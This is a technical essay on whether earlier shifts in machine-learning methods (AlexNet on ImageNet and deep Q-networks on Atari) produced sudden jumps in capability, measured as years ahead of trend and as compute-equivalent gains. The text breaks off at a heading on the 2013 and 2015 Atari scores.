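# AlexNet, deep Q-networks and transformers as precedents for jumps after paradigm switches in machine learning

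## What counts as a paradigm switch and how a jump is measured

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn skills from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers have changed their main methods several times since 2010. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network for labelling photographs, won a contest by such a wide margin that much of the field turned to neural networks. Deep Q-networks (2013) learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. In 2017 a program became the strongest Go player without studying any human games, and researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural network design used in today's language models. Reasoning models, which followed in 2024, are language models trained largely by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering.

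Each of these episodes was a paradigm switch, a change in the main method by which researchers build or train the leading systems in a field. Some researchers now expect another, from training on human examples to training on a system's own experience. People remember several of the earlier switches as leaps, so they are the obvious place to look for evidence of whether a new one would bring a sudden gain in ability. But a remembered leap can look much smaller when compared with the trend before it, and how much smaller depends on the metric.

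### Human examples and a system's own experience

Imitation training means training a system to reproduce human examples. A chess program learns by imitation when it is trained on a million positions from tournament games to predict the move the grandmaster played. Experience-driven training means training a system on the results of its own actions, scored by a reward. The same chess program could play against itself, receive +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and shift toward the moves that tended to precede wins. This is usually done with reinforcement learning, the family of algorithms that learn from reward. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes the two by who gathers the data, with people collecting and labeling it for imitation training and the system collecting it by acting in experience-driven training.

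The best-known case for the switch comes from Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Both have spent their careers on reinforcement learning, which is relevant when weighing their confidence. They grant that imitating people has given language models enormous breadth, but argue that developers have already used most of the high-quality human data that could still improve a strong model, or soon will. Existing data also can't include theorems that nobody has proved yet. They conclude that new data has to come from the agent (a system that acts and observes what follows) and has to improve as the agent does.

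"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes agents that learn continuously for months or years, whereas today's chatbots carry little from one conversation to the next. These agents would act through computers and instruments as well as dialogue. Their rewards would come from measured consequences, such as a resting heart rate, an exam result or the tensile strength of a material, instead of an expert's advance judgment of the answer. They would plan by predicting how their actions will affect the world, possibly using forms of reasoning no human uses. The paper's main example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error against software that checks proofs.

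AlphaProof also blurs the line between learning from human data and learning from experience, because it began with imitation. A common practice in training chatbots is even harder to classify: people rate the model's own answers, and the developer trains on the ratings. By the definition above, this only just counts as experience-driven. Silver and Sutton class it as human data because the rater judges an answer before anyone has seen its results, so a strategy the rater fails to appreciate goes unrewarded. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes an intermediate method for tasks that lack a reliable reward, in which a language agent tries its own actions and learns from the situations that result, without a score. A real switch would probably be more a change in the ratio of experience to human data (a thousand to one in AlphaProof's case) than a complete replacement.

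*Welcome to the Era of Experience* mostly argues that learning from experience can go beyond the limit of what imitation can achieve. That could be entirely right without establishing how fast progress will be, since a field can take one year or fifteen to pass such a limit.

A paradigm switch can change the architecture (the design of the network), the training signal (what the system learns from), or both. AlexNet and the transformer were new architectures still trained on human labels and human text. Deep Q-networks brought a new kind of network to a field that already trained systems on reward. Reasoning models mostly kept the transformer and changed the signal. The 2017 Go program stopped learning from human games and adopted a new network design at the same time, so further experiments are needed to determine how much each change contributed to its improvement. A move to experience-driven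 training changes the signal, and in that respect only the Go program and the reasoning models resemble it closely.

### Years of progress at once

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) provides the most developed measure of sudden progress. It examines the history of technology, from ship sizes to explosives, for discontinuities, which it defines as results far above the prior trend. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years by which the result arrived earlier than the trend predicted.

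To get the number, fit the prior trend, which is the line through the best results before the new method appeared. Read off what that line predicts for the date of the new result. Then:

discontinuity in years = (new result − predicted result) ÷ progress per year

Suppose the best program on some invented test scored 40 points in 2000, 44 in 2002 and 50 in 2005. That is 10 points in five years, or 2 a year. In 2007 a new method scores 84. The prior trend predicted 54, so the surplus is 30 points, and at 2 points a year the discontinuity is 15 years. AI Impacts calls anything from 10 to 100 years moderate and anything of at least 100 years large, which makes the invented program a moderate case. (If the test stops at 100 points it could never have been a large one. A perfect score in 2007 would have been only 23 years ahead.)

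A few conventions in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* affect its results. To fit a trend, the researchers pick a stretch of the record that looks like one trend and take the average progress between its first and last points. They expect trends to be linear or exponential and lean toward exponential in doubtful cases, where they do the same calculation on logarithms. They measure a jump by how many years it would have taken at the previous rate, minus the years that actually passed, so a field that stalls for a century and then returns to its old trend all at once scores zero. Because sparse or jagged records often produce apparent surprises, a researcher also judges by eye whether each discontinuity clearly departs from an established trend, and labels those that do "robust".

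The metric has to be chosen first, because the size of a jump depends on it. AI Impacts found an enormous discontinuity for nuclear weapons in energy released per unit of weight, but no clear progress in cost-effectiveness. Computing power creates a similar problem in machine learning. Benchmark scores rise when researchers find a better method and also when they spend more on hardware, and the two often happen together. If the 2007 program in the example also had a hundred times the usual computing budget, some of its 15 years of progress came from the extra computing power rather than the method.

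### Compute-equivalent gain

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which compute would have to increase for the old method to match it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) defined it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* for improvements that developers add to a model after its main training. If a model is trained with compute C and then improved, the gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated training compute at which a model without the improvement would perform equally well. For example, the gain is 5 if the model without the improvement would need five times the compute.

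Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, turned that single number into a function of compute. Their function f satisfies the following condition at every budget C where the comparison is possible:

the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C

So if f(1,000) = 5, the new method needs 200 units of compute to match what the old one does with 1,000.

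The value of f may vary with the compute budget. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains this with a graph of capability against training compute. Some improvements shift the whole line to the left by a fixed factor, so the gain is the same at every budget. Others make the line steeper, so the gap between old and new widens as compute grows.

In language modelling, the part of the error that training can remove falls roughly as a power of compute, C^−α, where a larger exponent α means faster improvement. Suppose a hypothetical old method has α = 0.05, a new one has α = 0.10, and the two perform equally at one unit of compute. With 100 units, the old method reduces its error to 100^−0.05, or about 0.79 of its starting value. The new method needs only 10 units to match that, so the compute-equivalent gain f(C), the old method's compute C divided by the compute the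 new method needs to match it, is f(100) = 10. With 10,000 units the old method reaches about 0.63, which the new one matches with 100 units, so f(10,000) = 100. In this example f(C) is the square root of C. A compute-equivalent gain that grows with compute is called a scale-dependent gain. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence of one when they compared transformers with the networks that preceded them. They also identify a better rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more data as a source of scale-dependent gain, separate from a simple difference in exponents.

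When f varies, the measured gain depends on which method's compute one holds fixed. Davidson and colleagues fix the compute of the new method. In the invented case, the new method with 100 units matches the old one with 10,000, for a gain of 100. Gundlach and colleagues fix the compute of the old method, and would report a gain of 10 when the old method has 100 units. Both calculations use the same two methods and the same curves, so a reader comparing published multipliers can be off by a factor of ten even if each multiplier was calculated correctly.

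The gain cannot always be expressed as a number. If the old method's performance levels off, no amount of compute lets it match the new method above that level, so the gain there is undefined or, loosely, infinite. Silver and Sutton's proposal would be an example if they are right that imitation has a hard ceiling. Even then, the gain just below the ceiling could be modest.

A gain on one test may also be a poor guide to gains on others. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human demonstrations and preferences, had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions. They estimate no gain on many other language benchmarks.

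### Jumps, slopes and gains that grow with compute

"Sudden progress" can take at least two shapes. If a score had been rising by 2 points a year and stood at 16 at the time of a switch, the trend would predict 18, 20, 22 and 24 for the next four years.

| Pattern | Four years before | Four years after | Lead over the trend, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level jump | 10, 12, 14, 16 | 28, 30, 32, 34 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
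| Slope change | 10, 12, 14, 16 | 21, 26, 31, 36 | 1.5, 3, 4.5, 6 |

A level jump is a one-time gain after which progress continues at its old rate. A slope change is a lasting rise in the rate, with or without a jump at the start. A slope change can produce a smaller gain than a level jump in the first year but be ahead by the fourth, and the difference then keeps growing.

The AI Impacts measure suits level jumps better than slope changes. When a faster trend seems to have begun, the researchers allow one surprising result and, if a second follows, start a new trend from there. This rule is sensible for forecasting, but it means that a slope change can transform a field and hardly register as a discontinuity. Land speed records are the extreme case. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the pace of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year, yet AI Impacts counted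 no discontinuity of even ten years when it measured against a single straight line through all the records. Slope changes probably matter at least as much as level jumps for judging whether a switch to experience-driven training would be disruptive.

A scale-dependent gain should be plotted against compute rather than years. For the invented pair of methods above, compute budgets of 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 units give gains of 10, 100 and 1,000. Suppose the leading developers multiply their budgets by a hundred every few years. Efficiency relative to the old method then rises tenfold each time. Plotted against years, this looks like a slope change caused by a steady stream of new ideas, even though there was only one new idea, at the start. If budgets stop growing, so does the gain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the steady algorithmic progress recorded in language models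 may be of this kind.

Scale-dependence also makes a switch hard to spot when it happens. In the invented example, the old and new methods perform equally well at one unit of compute, so a laboratory that tried the new one on a small budget would have seen no advantage.

The measured gain also depends on which old method is the baseline. If a third method always needs half the compute of the second, its gain over the first is 20 at a budget of 100 units and 200 at 10,000, but its gain over the second is 2 at every budget. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a series of models can show exponential progress relative to one baseline and none relative to another, so an estimate based on an old enough method can show progress even when the current method has stopped improving.

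### The scale and the length of the record

Suppose the best system on an image-labelling test gets 50% of images wrong in the first year and 40% in the second, and a new method gets 10% wrong in the third. The size of the discontinuity depends on whether one extrapolates the error, its logarithm, or its reciprocal (one divided by the error).

| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Predicted for year 3 | Actual | Discontinuity |
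|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 50% | 40% | 30% | 10% | 2 years |
| Logarithm of error (base 2) | −1.00 | −1.32 | −1.64 | −3.32 | 5.2 years |
| Reciprocal of error | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 14 years |

Two of the three scales show an unremarkable result and the third shows a moderate discontinuity, but there are reasons to prefer some scales over others. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* argues that raw error is unlikely to fall in a straight line, since cutting it from 50% to 49% ought to be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%, and treats the logarithm and the reciprocal as more plausible. The blog post *more on progress in image recognition* (2017) retracts an earlier claim on similar grounds. The claim was that image recognition was "slowing down" because accuracy was gaining fewer points each year, but accuracy has to flatten as it nears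 100%, however fast the errors are disappearing. These arguments count against raw error but don't settle the choice between the logarithm and the reciprocal, which give different results in the example.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks no measure of AI ability has units of equal size. A higher score is decent evidence that one system is better than another, but poor evidence of how much better. One of Lewis's examples is the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that a model can complete half the time. On METR's set of tasks, each extra 6 percentage points of raw score corresponds to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The same models therefore improve linearly in raw score and exponentially in time horizon, and neither measure is obviously the right one. Lewis adds that switching tests can make steady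 improvement look like acceleration if the new test separates models more sharply than the old one.

This is a serious problem for counting years of progress, but a smaller one for the compute-equivalent gain. Calculating that gain only requires showing that two systems perform equally well, and equal scores stay equal on a logarithmic scale, a reciprocal scale or any other scale that keeps the order. The choice of test still matters, as InstructGPT shows.

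A short record distorts the measured jump as much as a badly chosen scale does. If a slightly better entrant had made the first year's error in the example 44% instead of 50%, the discontinuity would have risen from 2 years to 6.5 on the raw scale, from 5.2 to 13.5 on the logarithm, and from 14 to 32 on the reciprocal. Epoch AI reports the same fragility in estimates of how fast software efficiency improves, where lines fitted to a handful of models have occasionally implied gains of 30,000 times per year.

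*How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) models the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a fixed yearly drift plus noise. In a forecast τ years ahead, the accumulated noise adds variance in proportion to τ, and estimating the drift from m past yearly changes adds variance in proportion to τ²/m. For a five-year forecast, the total is 5 + 25/20 = 6.25 times the variance of one year's noise if the drift is estimated from twenty past changes, and 5 + 25 = 30 times if it is estimated from one.

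AI Impacts accepts as few as two earlier results when measuring a jump. Two results are enough to draw a trend line but not to estimate the noise around it, so we can't tell whether a new result that misses the line is surprising. This problem applies to AlexNet, because the contest it won in 2012 had run only twice before.

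## 2010 to 2012: AlexNet and the ImageNet error rate

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs in nearly 22,000 categories, with labels that online crowd workers checked by hand. From 2010, researchers ran an annual contest using 1,000 of the categories. Each team trained a program on roughly 1.2 million labelled photographs, ran it on at least 100,000 new ones, and sent its answers to the organisers for marking (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014).

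Each photograph has one label, but many show several things. If a picture labelled "strawberry" also contains a bowl, a program that answers "bowl" hasn't really made a mistake. Each program therefore gives five guesses per photograph, and its top-5 error is the share of test photographs for which none of the five matches the label. Guessing at random would give a top-5 error of 99.5%.

The winners in 2010 and 2011 relied on features that people had designed. A feature is a numerical summary of part of an image. One popular kind, SIFT, records the directions in which brightness changes around a point. Each program computed many features for each photograph, combined them into a long list of numbers, and trained a fairly simple classifier to predict from the list what the photograph showed. A team from NEC Labs America and two universities won in 2010 with an error of 28.2%. Xerox's European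 research centre came second that year with 33.6%, then won in 2011 with 25.8%. It used an elaborate encoding called the Fisher vector, which describes how an image's features differ from those of a typical image.

### What AlexNet changed

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described a neural network, later known as AlexNet, that had 60 million adjustable weights and learned its own features from pixels. In the prologue to a reprint of the paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) recall that most vision researchers had assumed learning features this way would never work on natural photographs.

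The network has eight layers of weights, and the first five are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels of a 224 by 224 pixel image. A filter uses the same weights everywhere, so an edge detector learned in one corner works across the whole image, and the layer needs far fewer weights than one with separate weights for each position. Later layers detect patterns in the output of earlier ones. The last three layers are fully connected, which means every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. They turn the result into a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

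Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total x. AlexNet's rectified units output max(0, x), which is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Earlier networks usually used a function that flattens out for large inputs, which slows learning. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny colour photographs, a small network with rectified units reached 25% training error six times faster than the same network with the older units.

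A network with 60 million weights can memorise its training photographs instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. To reduce this risk, Krizhevsky and colleagues trained the network on random crops and mirror images of each photograph and used dropout, which sets the output of each unit in a layer to zero with probability one half at every training step. This keeps units from depending on the outputs of particular other units. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, but the network overfitted substantially without it.

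The team trained the network on two graphics processors, chips designed to draw video-game images that also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Each GTX 580 card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so the team put half the filters on each card and had the cards exchange data only at certain layers. About 90 passes through the training photographs took five to six days.

Most of AlexNet's lead of almost 10 percentage points in top-5 error over the best rival probably came from training a large convolutional network on this much data, because each refinement made only a small difference. Using the second card to double the number of filters cut the error by 1.2 points, normalising the units' outputs cut it by another 1.2, and averaging predictions over ten crops of each test photograph cut it by 1.3.

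AlexNet learned from the same human labels as its rivals, so this was still imitation training. But the training algorithm, rather than a programmer, now chose the features.

### The winning errors, and why AlexNet has two

The errors for 2010 to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues and the one for 2015 from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall from the year before |
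|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 47% |

The runner-up in 2012, a University of Tokyo team using Fisher vectors, had an error of 26.2%.

Many accounts give AlexNet's error as 15.3% instead of 16.4%. Both figures are correct, for different entries. A single network got 18.2%, and averaging five of them gave 16.4%. For another entry, the team first trained two further networks on the whole of ImageNet as it stood in late 2011, about 15 million photographs, and then adjusted them to the contest's categories. Averaging those two with the original five gave 15.3%. The Tokyo team used only the contest's own data, so 16.4% is the like-for-like comparison. The paper's abstract sets 15.3% beside the runner-up's 26.2%, which may be why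 the lower figure is so common. (The abstract on the conference's website, also by Krizhevsky and colleagues, adds to the confusion by giving 18.9% for AlexNet's error on the 2010 test photographs, where the paper itself has 17.0%.)

### Three, four or six years

AI Impacts drew a straight line through the winning error rates from 2010 and 2011, extended it to 2012, and converted AlexNet's lead over that line into years of progress at the 2010 to 2011 pace. It did this on three scales. For the logarithmic and reciprocal scales, the table uses the error rate as a fraction.

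| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | Predicted for 2012 | AlexNet | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 28.2% | 25.8% | 23.4% | 16.4% | 2.9 years |
| Logarithm (base 2) | −1.826 | −1.955 | −2.083 | −2.608 | 4.1 years |
| Reciprocal | 3.546 | 3.876 | 4.206 | 6.098 | 5.7 years |

These figures round to the 3, 4 and 6 years that AI Impacts reports, all short of the ten years it requires for a moderate discontinuity. The jumps are surprisingly small for an event that many people remember as the start of the deep learning revolution.

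But the prior trend here is one year's change between two teams, and small changes in what one counts greatly alter the answer. The first row below shows the published calculation, and the others show the same arithmetic with different figures.

| Figures used | Raw error | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published (28.2%, 25.8%, then 16.4%) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| AlexNet with outside data (15.3%) | 3.4 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
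| All results on the 2010 test photographs (28.2%, 25.7%, then 17.0%) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| NEC absent in 2010 (33.6%, 25.8%, then 16.4%) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Trend from the 2010 winner to the 2012 runner-up (28.2% to 26.2%) | 9.8 | 12.7 | 16.9 |

If NEC had not entered the ImageNet competition in 2010, AlexNet's error rate in 2012 would have been only slightly better than the trend from the previous two years. Without Xerox's entry in 2011, the best error rate that year would have been 31.0%, worse than in 2010, leaving no progress to extrapolate.

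The calculation that uses the 2012 runner-up departs from AI Impacts' method, because it draws on a result from the same year as AlexNet, but it still helps show how fast the old methods were improving. Their best error rate was slightly higher in 2012 than in 2011, and measured against that stall AlexNet counts as a moderate discontinuity on two of the three scales. Some of the stall was probably due to a harder test, though. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, which are hard to tell apart. AlexNet's design had an error rate of 17.0% on the 2010 photographs and 18.2% on the 2012 ones, so the newer test seems to have been about one percentage point harder.

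Using only the 2010 test photographs avoids this problem and gives results close to the published ones. That is some reason to trust "a few years" as the best estimate, even though the range around it runs from almost nothing to well over a decade. Luck in the choice of test photographs does not explain AlexNet's lead, since Russakovsky and colleagues calculated 99.9% confidence intervals of 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet's error rate and 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up's. AlexNet was plainly far better than its rivals in 2012, and the only uncertainty is how many years of progress its lead represented.

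### Graphics processors and the networks before AlexNet

Calculating AlexNet's compute-equivalent gain would require knowing how much compute the older methods would have needed to match it. Nobody appears to have published even how much compute its 2012 rivals used. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) think the saving was significant but don't try to estimate it. They make an educated guess that, in general, the first system to achieve a new capability may represent an efficiency gain of a hundredfold or more. AlexNet's gain could even be undefined, if the older methods could not have matched it with any amount of compute. The second, third and fourth teams in 2012 had error rates between 26.2% and 27.1%, which is consistent with the old approach levelling off, but a handful of entries on a harder test can't establish that.

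In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) described a program that trained convolutional networks on graphics processors 10 to 60 times faster than an optimised version on an ordinary processor. For one large network, a pass through the training data took 35 minutes instead of more than 35 hours. Some of their graphics cards were GTX 580s, the type AlexNet used. If AlexNet's speed-up was similar, its 10 to 12 card-days of training would have taken between three months and two years on one ordinary processor. Researchers have to train a network many times to find a good design, so probably no one could have built AlexNet in 2012 without graphics processors.

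The University of Amsterdam had already used a graphics processor to train a more conventional classifier for the 2011 contest, but it didn't win. Graphics processors helped convolutional networks a great deal, though, and the chips were improving quickly. Cireşan and colleagues found that their program ran two to three times faster on a newer generation of cards, with no other change.

Their paper is dated January 2011, twenty months before AlexNet's win, and reported improvements on three smaller benchmarks.

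| Benchmark | Earlier result | Cireşan and colleagues | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.40% | 0.35% | 13% |
| NORB (stereo images of objects) | 2.87% | 2.53% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs) | 20.40% | 19.51% | 4% |

The earlier MNIST result is the best from a convolutional network. The same Swiss group had recently reached an error rate of 0.35% with a large network of a simpler kind, also using a graphics processor. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) describes that work and mentions convolutional networks that already ran about a hundred times faster on such chips.

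These results make AlexNet look much less sudden. Researchers were already setting records with deep convolutional networks on graphics processors, and Krizhevsky and colleagues describe their two-card design as somewhat similar to the Swiss group's. A forecaster who followed the smaller benchmarks, not just ImageNet, had more than a year's warning of the 2012 jump. Part of that jump may reflect when someone first entered a large network of this kind in the contest.

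The size of the gain would have been hard to predict from the smaller benchmarks, though. Errors fell by 4% to 13% on those benchmarks and by 36% on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs and the ImageNet contest had more than a million, so this is the pattern we would expect if the gain grew with the scale of the problem. The evidence is only suggestive, because the benchmarks differ in much more than size and MNIST had little error left to remove. It does fit the 2017 prologue's explanation that deep networks disappointed people in the 1980s because there was too little labelled data and computation.

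Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-wrote the 2011 paper, makes a stronger claim for continuity. His own account, *Deep Learning Wins Contest on Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer Histological Images*, lists four contests that the group's networks won before AlexNet: Chinese handwriting in May 2011, traffic signs in August 2011, image segmentation in March 2012 and object detection in large images in September 2012. In SwissCognitive's *interview with jurgen schmidhuber* (2021), he says that rectified units and dropout helped AlexNet but weren't really needed to win vision contests. In his view, speeding up known training techniques with graphics processors was what mattered.

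Schmidhuber has a stake in who gets the credit, as do Krizhevsky and colleagues. The earlier wins support his argument on smaller problems, and the 2011 networks did use the older kind of unit. His argument is less convincing on ImageNet. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that they could not have experimented with such large networks without rectified units, and a sixfold reduction in training steps is equivalent to about two of the hardware upgrades that Cireşan and colleagues measured.

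Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, also place the start of the deep learning era before AlexNet, in about 2010. They cite a 2009 network with 100 million weights, trained on graphics processors, and 2010 networks with up to nine hidden layers. In their data on the compute used to train more than a hundred milestone systems, they see a change in the rate of growth around 2010 to 2012, but no break.

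Speech recognition is part of their argument. Deng, Yu and Hinton held a workshop on deep learning for speech in 2009, and by 2012 the four leading speech laboratories had jointly published their view that deep networks would bring major advances. Sevilla and colleagues conclude that the field accepted deep learning sometime between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet's win that September. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, a short collection of accuracy charts, instead places speech after vision. The dated workshop and publication are better evidence of the order, and they suggest that speech researchers adopted deep learning without AlexNet's example. They show when opinion changed, but not whether speech errors fell more abruptly than errors on ImageNet.

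### After 2012

AlexNet's year doesn't stand out much from the ones that followed it. The winning error fell by 9% between 2010 and 2011, by 36% in 2012, and then by an average of 40% a year until 2015. On a logarithmic scale, progress from 2012 to 2015 was nearly six times as fast as from 2010 to 2011. AlexNet was 4 years ahead of the 2010 to 2011 trend on that scale, and ResNet was 18 years ahead. The speed-up looks smaller in raw error, which fell by 4.3 percentage points a year after 2012 compared with 2.4 before, partly because there was less error left to remove.

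The error rate appears to have dropped suddenly with AlexNet and then fallen faster each year than it had before, and the faster decline soon mattered more than the initial drop. The earlier rate of decline comes from a single pair of contests, so exactly how many times faster the later decline was means little. But even if NEC had not entered in 2010 and the error had appeared to fall by 23% by 2011, it would still have fallen faster in each of the three years after AlexNet. Progress then slowed. *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives a winning error of 2.25% for 2017, down about 21% a year from 2015, and the organisers retired the image-labelling contest after that.

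Human performance is another benchmark. For *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), AI Impacts had five people try the task without training, and their median error was 19%. In an earlier experiment, the better of two trained annotators got 5.1%. Programs passed the untrained level with AlexNet, more than 14 years after the first attempts at image classification, and passed the trained level only three years later. Five volunteers are a small sample, but the contrast is large enough to hold even if the true untrained error rate is quite different from 19%.

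Much of the later progress came from extra effort. The first three contests attracted 21 teams in total, according to Russakovsky and colleagues, while 24 entered in 2013 alone and 36 in 2014. The vast majority of the 2013 entries used deep convolutional networks. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train milestone systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. AlexNet gave people a reason to use more compute, since Krizhevsky and colleagues had found that larger networks and longer training kept improving their results.

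Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, tried to separate these causes with a statistical model of ImageNet results. They found that better algorithms had contributed roughly as much as additional compute, but their ranges are wide. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports them as 25% to 70% of the gains for algorithms, 30% to 55% for compute and 10% to 30% for data. Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate that new algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

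Hernandez and Brown measured the same thing more directly, by retraining later networks until they matched a reconstruction of AlexNet. By 2019 the most efficient one needed 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. This estimate depends on the training procedure. Stopping AlexNet's original training run after 62 passes instead of 90 would have barely reduced its accuracy, but would have lowered the factor from 44 to 30. Smoothing the schedule by which the newer networks adjusted their weights often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

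GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, and ShuffleNet later raised that factor to 21 and then 25. Hernandez and Brown credit these gains to a series of separate inventions, including better normalisation between layers and connections that let information skip some layers. The fast progress after 2012 therefore depended on a steady supply of further ideas as well as on the switch itself.

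## 2012 to 2015: Deep Q-networks and the Atari scores

A year after AlexNet's win, the London company DeepMind used a smaller network of the same kind to play video games. The team ran it on Krizhevsky's graphics-processor code, which accepts only square images, so they cropped the game screens. Their program, the deep Q-network (DQN), later learned to play dozens of Atari games from the screen and the score.

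### The Arcade Learning Environment

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software that lets a program play games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console with 128 bytes of working memory. The program receives the screen, 160 by 210 pixels in up to 128 colours, and picks one of 18 joystick actions. Its reward is usually the change in the game's score. To measure general skill, the researchers tuned their agents on five games and then tested them on 50 others.

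Their learning agents were linear: they predicted future reward as a weighted sum of features. The simplest feature set divides the screen into 16 by 14 tiles and records whether each of the 128 colours appears in each tile, which gives 28,672 yes-or-no features. After every action, an algorithm called Sarsa adjusts the weights to move the agent's prediction closer to the reward it just received plus its new prediction of future reward.

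Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, or play-throughs of a game. Learned play beat simple baselines, such as random button presses, in 40 of 55 games. On Asterix, the best linear agent scored 987, compared with 288 for random play and 620 for a person who had never played an Atari game. In Tennis, however, the best policy was not to play.

These agents learned entirely from their own games, except for a little human play that helped to separate each game's background from its moving objects. Learning from experience was therefore already the normal method on Atari. DQN kept the reward but replaced the hand-designed features with a network that learned its own, much as AlexNet had done in image recognition. Any jump in DQN's scores is therefore evidence about learned features, and only indirectly about a switch from imitation to experience.

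### How a deep Q-network learns

The Q in "Q-network" refers to the action value Q(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible from then on. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a point scored 100 steps from now is worth 0.99^100, or about 0.37 of a point. An agent with the true action values could play as well as possible by always taking the action with the highest value.

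The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, where r is the immediate reward and s′ is the situation that follows:

Q(s, a) = the average of [r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all next actions a′]

An agent can learn from this equation before it knows the true values. After each action, it has observed r and has its own estimates for s′. Putting these into the brackets gives the target, which is usually a little better than the old estimate because it includes one real reward.

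In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a network to estimate Q from the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels in grey. The network takes in several screens because a single one would not show which way a ball is moving. Two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, feed a fully connected layer of 256 units, and the output layer gives one estimate for each action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acts at random to discover alternatives. All its actions are random at first, and 10% are after a million frames.

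Successive screens are nearly identical, which makes them poor training examples. Worse, the agent's current behavior determines what it sees next. If it mostly moves left, nearly all its new examples come from the left side of the screen. DQN therefore uses experience replay, which stores the last million steps, each with its screens, action, reward and next screens, and trains on random batches of 32. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that performance deteriorated severely when DeepMind switched replay off.

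Suppose one update takes place in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The network estimates values of 2.0 for moving left, 1.8 for staying still and 1.5 for moving right. The agent moves left and the ball breaks a brick. The reward is 1, because during training DeepMind counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, however many points the game awarded. On the next screen the three estimates are 2.2, 2.5 and 1.9.

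target = 1 + 0.99 × 2.5 = 3.475

error = 3.475 − 2.0 = 1.475

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the square of this error. If one adjustment closes a tenth of the gap, the estimate for moving left rises from 2.0 to about 2.15. If the episode had ended with that action, the target would have been just the reward of 1, and the estimate would have fallen.

The 2013 program computed its targets with the same weights it was adjusting. The next screen looks much like the current one, so an adjustment that raises the current screen's estimate of 2.0 will probably also raise the next screen's estimate of 2.5. If the 2.5 rose to 2.6, the target would rise to 3.574. The 2015 version computed targets with a second network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) explains that this target network is identical to the first except that it copies the first network's weights only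 at fixed intervals. The next screen's estimate therefore stays at 2.5 between copies.

Much of DQN was old. Researchers had already combined Q-learning with replay and a simple neural network, and Mnih and colleagues started from TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from two decades earlier that also trained a neural network using reward. But attempts to repeat TD-Gammon's success in other games had gone less well. Researchers also knew that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, with its estimates growing ever larger, so most had kept to linear methods. DQN's estimates didn't diverge on any of the first seven games, although no theorem guaranteed that they wouldn't.

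### The scores in 2013 and 2015

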